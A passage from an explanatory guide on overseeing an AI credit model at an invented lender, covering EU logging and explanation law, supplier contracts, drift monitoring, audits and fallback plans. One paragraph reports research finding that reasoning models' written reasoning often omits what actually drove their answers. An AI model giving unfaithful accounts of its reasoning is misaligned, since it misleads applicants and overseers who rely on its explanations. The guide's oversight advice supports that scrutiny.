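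Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the result, but the article doesn't require a credit model's logs to name the reviewer. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework that uses AI agents to find gaps in compliance, treats the operator's identity as a mandatory field and flags any log that lacks a link to the system's version. A lender that wants to reconstruct its decisions should record both, even where the law doesn't require it.

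Existing systems may not record who checked an AI output. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging software to trace errors in its AI features and to prepare for Article 12. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual reviewer. To identify reviewers, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, and it might have faced privacy objections.

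Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Banks and other institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. These duties and the oversight duties both start in December 2027 for credit models.

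Keeping records for six months is not enough for many disputes. Seven months after a patient's vitamin D test, an independent reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to cover it. A lender should keep its records at least until the deadlines for complaints and legal claims have passed, and longer if a case is still open.

A log can also comply with Article 12 and still be nearly useless as evidence of oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record that can't be used to answer the question in dispute can't show that effective oversight of the decision was possible. For example, a list of 300 approvals with exact times doesn't show whether the reviewer had the power to refuse any of them.

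### The right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

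The EU court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used and how, so that she can contest the result. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

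The invented lender can write such an explanation from its record: "We found income of $3,100 a month. At $3,600, with everything else unchanged, our model would have recommended approval." The applicant would see that her second job was missing. She could not have learned that from a leaflet about how the model generally works, because it would not describe the procedure actually applied to her. The lender should calculate the $3,600 figure when it makes the decision, since the model version may no longer be available when she asks. In the Austrian case, a national court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, more than five years before the EU court's ruling.

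This right covers automated decisions, so it may not apply to a refusal that a person has thoroughly reviewed. But the SCHUFA ruling makes that uncertain where reviewers rely heavily on the score, so it is safer to prepare an explanation for every refusal.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

The lender can write that explanation only if it has the necessary information. Jankov and Piernot warn in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A credit decision may depend on a software supplier, a cloud company, the developer of a language model and the lender's own rules. The lender's systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or later processing that shaped the result.

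The AI Act closes only part of this gap. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider and its component suppliers, but not between the provider and the lender. Article 21 lets an authority demand the logs that a provider controls, but it gives the lender no such power, so the lender has to obtain access by contract. A contract that gave the lender this access would have helped with the appeal.

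| Contract term | Why the lender needs it |
|---|---|
| The supplier returns the exact model version with every output | To know which version recommended the decline |
| The supplier gives notice of changes to models, prompts and settings, and keeps a dated log | To check whether a change caused the error |
| The supplier keeps its logs for as long as the lender may face claims, and hands them over if the contract ends | To have evidence in a dispute that lasts years |
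| The supplier keeps old versions available or reruns cases on request | To test the corrected income on the version used in March |
| The supplier helps to explain results and allows disclosure to applicants, regulators and courts | To stop a confidentiality clause from blocking an explanation |
| The supplier obtains the same terms from its own suppliers | To cover the language model behind the supplier's product |

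A small lender may be unable to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, but it can store its own prompts, inputs, outputs and thresholds, and choose a fixed model version if the company offers one. If it still could not explain a refusal, it should not use that model to recommend refusals.

AI agents widen the gap. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from the source data to the final action and its effects, with an entry for every handover between agents. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because there is no shared mechanism for combining their evidence (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). The lender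 can at least require every system to attach the same case number.

### What a record cannot prove

A log is more reliable evidence of a careless review than of a careful one. A reviewer who approves a refusal after 1.2 seconds cannot have read the file, but one who had it open for 11 minutes and 40 seconds may have studied it or been away from her desk. The list of opened documents provides more evidence, but a reviewer who knows that the lender counts them can open all five without reading them. The lender still needs seeded errors and blind reviews to check whether reviewers are thinking about the cases.

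Written reasons have a similar limit, because a reviewer can decide first and find a reason afterwards, or ask a language model to write one. Mototsugu Shiraki, another contributor to the forum discussion, warned that people can rewrite their reasons to fit the outcome. The lender can lock the reason before the decision takes effect and date any later addition separately. This prevents the reviewer from changing the reason after a complaint, but it doesn't prove that the reason was her own or that it persuaded her.

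Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid digital signature shows that nobody has altered a record since a particular system signed it. It does not show that the record is complete or true, and it doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. The lender should therefore keep the logs where neither the AI system nor the people under review can change them, and treat a missing record as a failure rather than as a sign that nothing went wrong.

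Kainan and Hershman's format also stores an AI agent's written reasoning. An investigator may find it useful, but it is not a reliable account of what caused the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, but a lender would need evidence that its own model is different before giving an applicant the model's written reasoning as the explanation for a refusal. The lender learns more by changing one input, such as income, and running the model again, several times if the output varies.

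Complete records also create risks. At 300 reviews a day, the lender adds about 75,000 records a year, many of them linked to bank statements, payslips and letters about illness or parental leave. Anyone who stole these files would have much of what they needed to impersonate the applicants. The records also show what each reviewer did minute by minute, which managers could misuse.

The lender can reduce the risk by linking to the original documents instead of copying them, and by storing a digital fingerprint of each one to show whether it has changed. It can replace reviewers' names with codes, let only a few people match the codes to names, and log who opens the archive. Each record needs a deletion date, because the GDPR doesn't allow an organisation to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The same date has to apply to the linked documents. If the lender deletes a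 payslip after a year and keeps only its fingerprint, an underwriter can no longer check the payslip that the reviewer failed to open.

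## Detecting drift and changes in the model

The lender's faulty income comparison ran for seven weeks and was discovered only because one applicant appealed. Most refused applicants never appeal, so the lender needs to notice for itself when its decisions get worse. *Drift* is a change in the cases, the world or the model that alters performance after deployment.

### Five ways performance changes

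| What changes | Example at the lender | Where it may show first |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants | The lender advertises on a delivery app and attracts more gig workers | A comparison of new applications with old ones |
| The link between facts and outcomes | A large employer cuts overtime, so applicants with the same payslips as before default more often | Missed repayments |
| The supplier's model | The supplier updates the language model that reads bank statements | A fixed set of test cases |
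| The lender's own prompts or data | A credit agency starts reporting repayments weekly instead of monthly, so debts look a quarter of their size | Test cases for a prompt, a comparison of inputs for a data feed |
| The reviewers | After months of agreeing with the model, reviewers open fewer documents | Seeded errors |

The lender has to find out which of these happened, because retraining the model on gig workers' loans would not fix a badly worded prompt. It also helps to change one thing at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, treats changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each separately before testing both together.

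In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from four industries and tested them on later data without retraining. Performance got worse over time in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long period and then failed abruptly. The study covered an earlier generation of small prediction models rather than language models, and the 91 per cent figure does not show how quickly a particular credit model will deteriorate. But the abrupt failures are a good reason not to rely on an annual check.

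### Comparing new applications with old ones

The cheapest monitor compares this month's applications with those the lender used to build or test the model. Lenders often use the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort applications into groups, work out each group's old and new share of the total, and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender's delivery-app advertisement triples the share of gig workers.

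| Applicant's work | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Self-employed | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Gig work | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.123** |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 is worth investigating, and anything higher is a large shift. Here gig workers account for nearly all of the 0.123. They are the group that has appeared least often in the model's data, so somebody should check how well it performs for them.

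The index measures how far the mix of applicants has changed, not whether decisions have got worse. It would rise just as much if the new applicants were unusually easy to assess, and it would stay near zero after the overtime cuts if the payslips looked the same as before. It can also miss a change in how facts combine. For example, incomes and debts might each keep the same distribution while the largest debts become concentrated among applicants with the smallest incomes.

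The index would also have missed the faulty prompt, because the applicants and their documents had not changed. The lender could have found a clue by also applying the index to the model's intermediate results, such as the gap between the income an applicant stated and the income the software found.

### Waiting for outcomes

Repayment records are more direct evidence. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's thresholds.

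If the lender judges a loan by whether the borrower defaults within a year, it can't fully judge this March's approvals until next March, and by then it will have approved about 200,000 more. Missed first payments show up within weeks. They are a good way to detect fraud and plainly unaffordable loans, but not borrowers who get into trouble slowly.

Helping borrowers can also hide the model's mistakes. In a case study from the FSB's June 2026 consultation report, a regional bank used machine learning to look for small businesses whose cash flow was deteriorating. In 2022 the bank identified over 95 per cent of bad loans at least three months before the businesses had trouble repaying, and by stepping in early it prevented defaults by more than 80 per cent of the at-risk borrowers it identified. But unless the bank records the rescue, a rescued loan looks like a sound approval in the repayment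 data, so a model that approved more and more doubtful loans could seem to be performing as well as before.

Drift is harder to detect among declined applicants, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose gig workers become more reliable borrowers than they were when the lender built its model. The model keeps declining them, so the lender has no repayment records to reveal the mistake, and the loans it approves perform as well as before. Retraining doesn't fix this if the new training data include only approved loans.

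The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. One in 50 would be four a day, or about 1,000 a year. If 30 per cent of them defaulted at a cost of $2,000 each and the rest earned the lender $300 each, the experiment would cost about $390,000 a year. If fewer than about 13 per cent defaulted, the lender would have made money by approving them all. Some of these borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay, so the lender should keep the loans small and choose from applicants who only just missed approval.

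Lenders have cheaper sources of evidence about refused applicants, but each has a bias. Credit files may show whether a refused applicant repaid another loan, but only for people another lender accepted. Applicants whom a reviewer approved against the model's advice have repayment records, but the reviewer picked them because they looked safe. An expert's blind re-examination of declined files covers everyone and takes only days, but it shows only whether the expert would have approved the loan.

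### Auditing straight-through approvals

The lender can also audit the 700 approvals a day that nobody examines, without waiting for repayments. Each day, reviewers examine 50 of them chosen at random. At 12 minutes each, this takes ten more reviewer-hours a day, so the lender needs nearly two more reviewers. Normally about 12 of the 700 approvals, or 1.7 per cent, are wrong, so 250 audits over a five-day week should find about 4.3 errors. If the error rate doubled, they should find about 8.6.

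The count varies by chance even when nothing has changed. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of exactly *k* errors when the average is λ:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

The chance of nine or more errors is one minus the sum of the chances of zero to eight. With an average of 4.3, that chance is about 3 per cent each week, so an alarm set at nine would sound falsely about once every seven or eight months. If the average doubles to 8.6, the chance rises to 49 per cent, and the alarm would take two weeks on average to sound. Each of those weeks adds 60 wrong approvals, which cost $120,000 at $2,000 each.

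A larger sample separates the two situations better. The alarm levels below keep false alarms at about 3 per cent of weeks.

| Audits a day | Reviewer-hours a day | Alarm at | Chance per week of catching a rise of half | Chance per week of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9 errors | 20% | 49% |
| 100 | 20 | 15 errors | 31% | 73% |
| 200 | 40 | 26 errors | 50% | 94% |

Going from 50 to 100 audits a day costs $3,750 more a week. When the error rate doubles, the alarm then goes off after an average of 1.4 weeks instead of 2.1, which saves about $82,000 each time. The extra audits are worth the money only if the error rate doubles more often than about once every five months. A lender with a steadier model could keep the 50 audits and add a second alarm that goes off at 26 errors over four weeks. Four weeks at 50 audits a day covers as many cases as one week at 200, so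 this alarm is as good at catching a small, lasting rise, but slower.

These figures assume that auditors find every error. If they find 65 per cent, as the lender's reviewers did in the seeded-error test, they will report 2.8 errors in a normal week and 5.6 after the error rate doubles. An alarm set at nine reported errors would catch the doubling in only one week in nine. The lender should base the alarm on the number of errors its auditors usually find. An alarm set at seven would catch the doubling in a third of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Auditors who wrongly object to 2 per cent of sound approvals will also raise about five mistaken objections a week, more than the number of real errors in a normal week, so a senior underwriter has to confirm each objection before it counts.

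The audit covers only approvals. The faulty prompt harmed only applicants who were recommended for refusal, so the audit would have missed all of them.

### When the supplier changes the model

A language model that the lender uses through a supplier's online service can change without the lender doing anything, whereas a model that runs on the lender's own computers changes only when somebody there changes it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that a changed model may become less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or answer in a format that the customer's software can't read. *AI Assurance* points out that monitoring for crashes and slow responses can miss a loss of accuracy, because the service still seems to be working.

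An early comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 per cent in its March 2023 version to 51 per cent in its June version. Customers could at least see that these were two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer test in which Kirgis and colleagues tried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

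Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months to find out how often hosted models change (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). They sent each model the letter "x" and asked for one token, the small unit of text a language model produces at each step. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged several requests from each of two periods and measured the gap between the averages. They then shuffled the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large.

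The study found 37 likely changes. The method can detect very slight retraining and costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods tested. It shows that something changed, which could be the supplier's hardware, but not whether the answers got worse. Only 23 per cent of the services the study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, return the probabilities the method needs.

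Suppliers announce only some of these changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that suppliers give dates for replacing or retiring a model, but not for changes to how they run a model that keeps its name. A lender may then hold a validation report for a model it no longer uses. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes this break in accountability.

Even announced changes can come quickly. According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, yet in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for a version of GPT-4.1. Mistral, a French supplier with the same policy, also gave about three months for one of its large models. A lender that takes four months to validate a replacement can't rely on getting six months' notice.

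The lender's best protection is a fixed set of past applications with known correct answers. It should rerun the set after every announced update, and weekly to catch unannounced ones. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of cases in which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one. If 15 of 500 test applications get a different recommendation, drift is 3 per cent. Some of the new answers may be improvements, so the comparison is mainly useful for identifying which 15 files the lender should read.

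A three per cent difference may also be ordinary variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of a model gave different answers when run again 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. The lender should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often its answers differ before comparing it with the new one.

A model can get worse without affecting this statistic. If the new version still recommends "decline" but now reads the applicant's income as $2,400 instead of $3,100, the recommendation is the same but the explanation is wrong. *RADE* recommends also scoring the content of answers and adding new cases that differ from the old ones. The lender's faulty prompt would have passed any test set that had no applicants with wages in two accounts. Stored test files also can't reveal a fault in a live data feed.

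Prompts need the same tests as models, and limits on who can edit them. Chauvin and colleagues note that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Two of the incidents were later blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

### Shifts in override rates

Overrides can give the fastest warning, because reviewers see new cases every day. On a normal day the lender's reviewers override about 24 of their 300 recommendations. If errors in that queue doubled from 28 to 56 and reviewers still caught 65 per cent, they would make about 41 overrides. Chance rarely produces a jump that large, so a manager could notice it within a day or two.

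The number of overrides can stay steady even when the model and its reviewers are both getting worse. If the model's errors doubled while the reviewers' catch rate halved, the reviewers would still make about 23 overrides, so the lender has to read the chart alongside its seeded-error results.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

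In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

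Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital does before using the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points to weaknesses in the model itself, such as its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. On either account, the model was probably weak at Michigan from the start, which makes this more a failure to test locally than a case of drift.

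The same hospital did see drift in April 2020. It switched the alerts off after Covid-19 changed its mix of patients and the model began to raise false alarms.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Each hospital acted on the new model's alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. A lender could similarly test a replacement credit model by running it silently before switching to it.

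| At the four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alert level set to catch 60 per cent of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The revised model was better everywhere, but most of its alerts were still false. The score at which it caught 60 per cent of cases varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

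### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, also ran a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. It relied on an algorithm to forecast what each house would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. In November it cut the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow closed the business and announced plans to lay off about a quarter of its staff. The business lost about $881 million that year.

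Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. His explanation is consistent with a change in the link between facts and outcomes, since prices had risen unusually fast in early 2021 and then more slowly. But Opendoor, a rival, was buying houses in the same market and reported no comparable write-down that quarter.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had offered more than its algorithm and analysts estimated houses were worth, to win more of them. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had also stopped analysts from correcting the algorithm's prices. If these accounts are right, a monitor that checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would have missed part of the problem. Zillow was also short of renovation workers, so it held houses for longer and had to forecast prices further ahead. Owners are more likely to accept an offer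 that is too high than one that is too low, so even a company whose algorithm is right on average will overpay for the houses it buys.

These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The delay made each problem worse, because Zillow was buying more than three houses for every sale that could show whether its prices were right.

### Acting on an alarm

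The FSB's consultation report advised firms to decide, before seeing a model's outputs, which results are acceptable, which need investigation and which indicate a serious problem. It also advised assigning monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system. The final version still includes regular testing and monitoring among its 12 practices, according to DIGIT.

The lender's plan might look like this. The time limits are examples, not the FSB's.

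| Result | Who acts, and by when | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| More changed recommendations in the fixed test set than normal variation explains | Engineer on duty, the same day | Return to the previous version if possible, and send the changed cases to the validators |
| Nine confirmed errors in a week's audit | Head of validation, by the end of the next working day | Look for a shared cause, check the change log, audit 200 more approvals |
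| Evidence that the error rate really has risen | Accountable owner, within one more working day | Limit straight-through approvals to small loans, send more cases to reviewers, or stop the model |
| PSI above 0.25 for an important input | Head of validation, within a week | Measure the error rate in the group that grew |

The response to nine errors begins with a check because the alarm is often false. If the error rate were doubled in one week out of 20, fewer than half of the alarms would be real. The extra audit takes 40 hours, two-thirds of the team's daily review capacity, so the owner should decide beforehand which work will wait. The deadlines are short because a doubled error rate adds 12 wrong approvals every working day. If the alarm went to a committee that met monthly, the lender could make about 250 extra wrong approvals before anyone discussed the alarm.

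The FSB suggested further tests and closer monitoring for mildly worrying results. For others, it suggested temporary measures such as adjusting the outputs, adding human oversight or restricting the model to lower-risk work. For poor results, it suggested updating, redeveloping or retiring the model. Extra oversight is possible only if the lender has reviewers to spare. The FSB also warned that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. Before accepting an update, the lender should find out whether its supplier allows this, or the engineer on duty may have no earlier version to return to.

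## Carrying on when the model fails or is withdrawn

If the engineer has no earlier version to return to, the lender has to decide loans using a prepared alternative, called its *fallback*. The lender may need one because the model has drifted, the supplier's service has broken down, a government has ordered the supplier to switch the service off, or intruders have got into the lender's own systems.

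### How higher output makes a stoppage worse

Without the model, a reviewer takes about 40 minutes to read an application, work out the applicant's income and debts, and decide. The ten reviewers have 3,600 minutes a day between them, so they can decide 90 of the day's 1,000 applications, and the other 910 wait. After 19 working days, about 17,300 applications are waiting. At that rate, the team would need another 192 working days to decide them, even if nobody else applied.

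The lender would need 111 people to keep up by hand. If it received 90 applications a day before it bought the model to grow, it never employed that many. Its output has risen elevenfold, but without the model it can still decide only 90 applications a day. Further growth widens the gap. If applications rise by a fifth, two more reviewers are enough while the model works, but a stoppage then leaves 1,092 applications a day undecided.

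The backlog will also remain when the model returns. About 5,200 of the 17,300 waiting applications will need a 12-minute review, and new applications already fill the reviewers' day. Two extra reviewers would take 86 working days to complete these reviews. Managers will be tempted to skip them, but that would add about 225 wrong decisions if reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors, as they did in the seeded-error test.

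### The withdrawal of June 2026

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to force the withdrawal. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

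The order applied only to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by the British radio station LBC. But Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)), so even an American company with only American staff lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

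There is little public evidence of how customers kept working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security teams that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in software and test their defences. More than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards less transparent workarounds. At a lender, for example, staff who lose an approved tool might paste applicants' bank statements into their own chatbot accounts, so the fallback plan should list the tools they are allowed to use.

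The withdrawal was a fairly mild test for customers. It came three days after Fable 5's public launch (Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026)), too soon for many companies to have built a critical process on it. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could probably have gone back to an older one.

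A similar order could do more damage to a process that had relied on one model for a year. The 19 days included 12 weekdays, enough for the invented lender to build up a queue of about 10,900 applications. This could happen even if the lender kept its credit model and lost only the language model that compares incomes. If a person needed five minutes for each comparison, the 1,000 comparisons a day would take 83 hours, and the whole team has only 60.

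### Who may stop the model

The accountable owner can't always be at work, so the lender should name several people on each shift who can stop the model without asking anyone. Only the owner should be able to restart it, after the validators have confirmed the repair. The plan should also list signals for stopping the model, such as a security alert, a legal order, or the same serious fault in several files.

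Stopping the model costs money, though. If one in ten of the 910 delayed applicants borrows elsewhere, and the lender would have earned $300 from each, it loses $27,300 for each day of the stoppage. That is more than the $24,000 a day that the doubled error rate cost in the earlier audit example, so a full stop would be a poor response to that problem. But if the lender finds that outsiders can manipulate the model's decisions, it should stop the model at once, because it can't put a limit on the loss.

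In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models it runs for research (OpenAI's *Control Room*). The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not cover the services its customers use.

The lender receives an application about every 29 seconds in an eight-hour day, so a 35-second stop would let one or two more through. But OpenAI's 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time taken to detect the problem. The lender's weekly audit took an average of two weeks to detect a doubled error rate, so faster detection would help far more than a faster switch. The lender could more easily copy OpenAI's rule for a failure of the stop system. If the daily monitoring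 report doesn't arrive, the lender's software could hold all straight-through approvals until somebody finds out why.

A supplier can also stop a single request. Under *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI can block a request that breaks its policy, and it tells developers that their software should then stop sending out further actions. The lender's software should pass such a case to a person, along with a list of the steps already completed. If it starts again instead, it may ask the applicant for the same documents twice or prepare a second payment.

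### Reduced modes

The lender can prepare several *reduced modes* between full use of the model and none, in which the model does less of the work or a simpler tool does some of it. The figures below assume that half of the 700 approvals that normally go straight through are for small loans, and that a simple scoring formula can safely approve 300 applications a day.

| Mode | When it fits | Decided per day | Left waiting |
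|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | Normal conditions | 1,000 | 0 |
| Only small loans go straight through | Errors have increased, but the cause seems limited | 650 | 350 |
| A scoring formula approves the clearest cases, and staff decide others by hand | The supplier's service is down | 390 | 610 |
| A reviewer examines every recommendation | The model works, but the lender no longer trusts it to approve loans alone | 300 | 700 |
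| Staff decide everything by hand | The lender trusts neither the model nor the formula | 90 | 910 |

The formula could be a traditional scorecard that gives points for a few facts, such as income and missed payments, and runs on the lender's own computers. It will be less accurate than the model, so the lender should use it only to approve loans, not to refuse them. Its approvals are still straight-through decisions, so the validators have to test it before anyone needs it.

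Reviewing every recommendation works only if reviewers can still rely on the income figures and summaries on their screens. If they have to rebuild these from the documents, each review will take closer to 40 minutes than 12, and the lender will be almost back to working by hand.

OpenAI used a reduced mode in 2026. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training and tests continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The smaller runs also gave it evidence about whether the safeguards worked. A lender that lets only small loans go through automatically can gather similar evidence by auditing more of those loans before it restores full use.

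### A second supplier

Many firms depend on outside suppliers for their most important AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53 per cent of British financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In June, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms plan how they would move to another supplier or to manual work for uses that are both important and risky.

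A second supplier's model can differ from the first in the same ways an updated version can, so it needs its own calibration. At a reported confidence of 98 per cent, for example, the first model might be right 94 per cent of the time and the second only 85 per cent.

The lender therefore has to prepare the second model while the first still works. If it runs the second model on 50 applications a day, without using the results in its decisions, it will have 1,000 comparisons after 20 working days, enough for a rough calibration. It pays for both models on those 50 applications, and somebody has to read the files on which the models disagree. After that, it can run the second model on fewer applications, and run the fixed test set whenever either supplier changes its model.

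Both suppliers could still fail together, because they may rent computers from the same cloud company or be subject to the same government's orders. When a large supplier fails, its other customers may also rush to the same alternative, which may not have the capacity to serve them all. The Financial Stability Board suggests asking a supplier how it has tested its ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy. The lender could protect itself from a supplier's outage by running a model on its own computers, but it would need the hardware and the engineers to maintain it.

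### What regulators expect

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services in general, and a model that a bank uses over the internet will normally count as one. It generally does not cover non-bank lenders, but they could still use it as a checklist.

Under DORA, firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and, before signing a new one, consider whether it would make them too dependent on a single supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, they need an exit strategy that identifies alternatives and includes a tested plan for switching to them. The contract for such a service must also require the supplier to keep providing it during a transition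 period.

A transition period can help when a contract ends in a dispute or a supplier retires a product. It would not have helped customers in June 2026, because a supplier can't keep providing a service that its government has ordered it to withdraw. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

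British regulators have focused on whether firms understand what they depend on. The FCA's warning in October about overreliance on AI providers followed several others. In March it identified the reliance of fund managers and other investment firms on outside providers as a concentration risk (Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*). In April, after working with about 140 firms, it reported that the firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026).

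In its January report, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on AI and warned about dependence on a few American technology companies. It gave the Amazon Web Services outage of autumn 2025 as an example and recommended stress tests for AI risks. These tests could reveal problems that no single lender can see, such as 30 lenders planning to fall back on the same second supplier.

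### Reserve staff and the queue

The lender can't keep 101 people idle in case the model stops, but it can decide which applications must not wait and keep enough reserve staff for those. If one application in five is urgent, that makes 200 a day. Each person decides nine a day by hand, so the lender needs 23 people at work, which is 13 more than it has. The extra 13 could be former underwriters who now do other jobs at the company, or staff from an outside firm. Either way, before any stoppage they need training, computer access and the authority to decide applications.

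British rules require banks and many other large financial firms to set an *impact tolerance*, the greatest disruption they will accept, for each important service. The invented lender might set a limit of two working days for urgent loans and 20 for the rest. It should stop accepting applications if waiting times are going to exceed those limits. If it had ten reviewers and no reserve staff, and stopped accepting applications after three days, about 2,700 would remain, which the team could clear in 30 working days.

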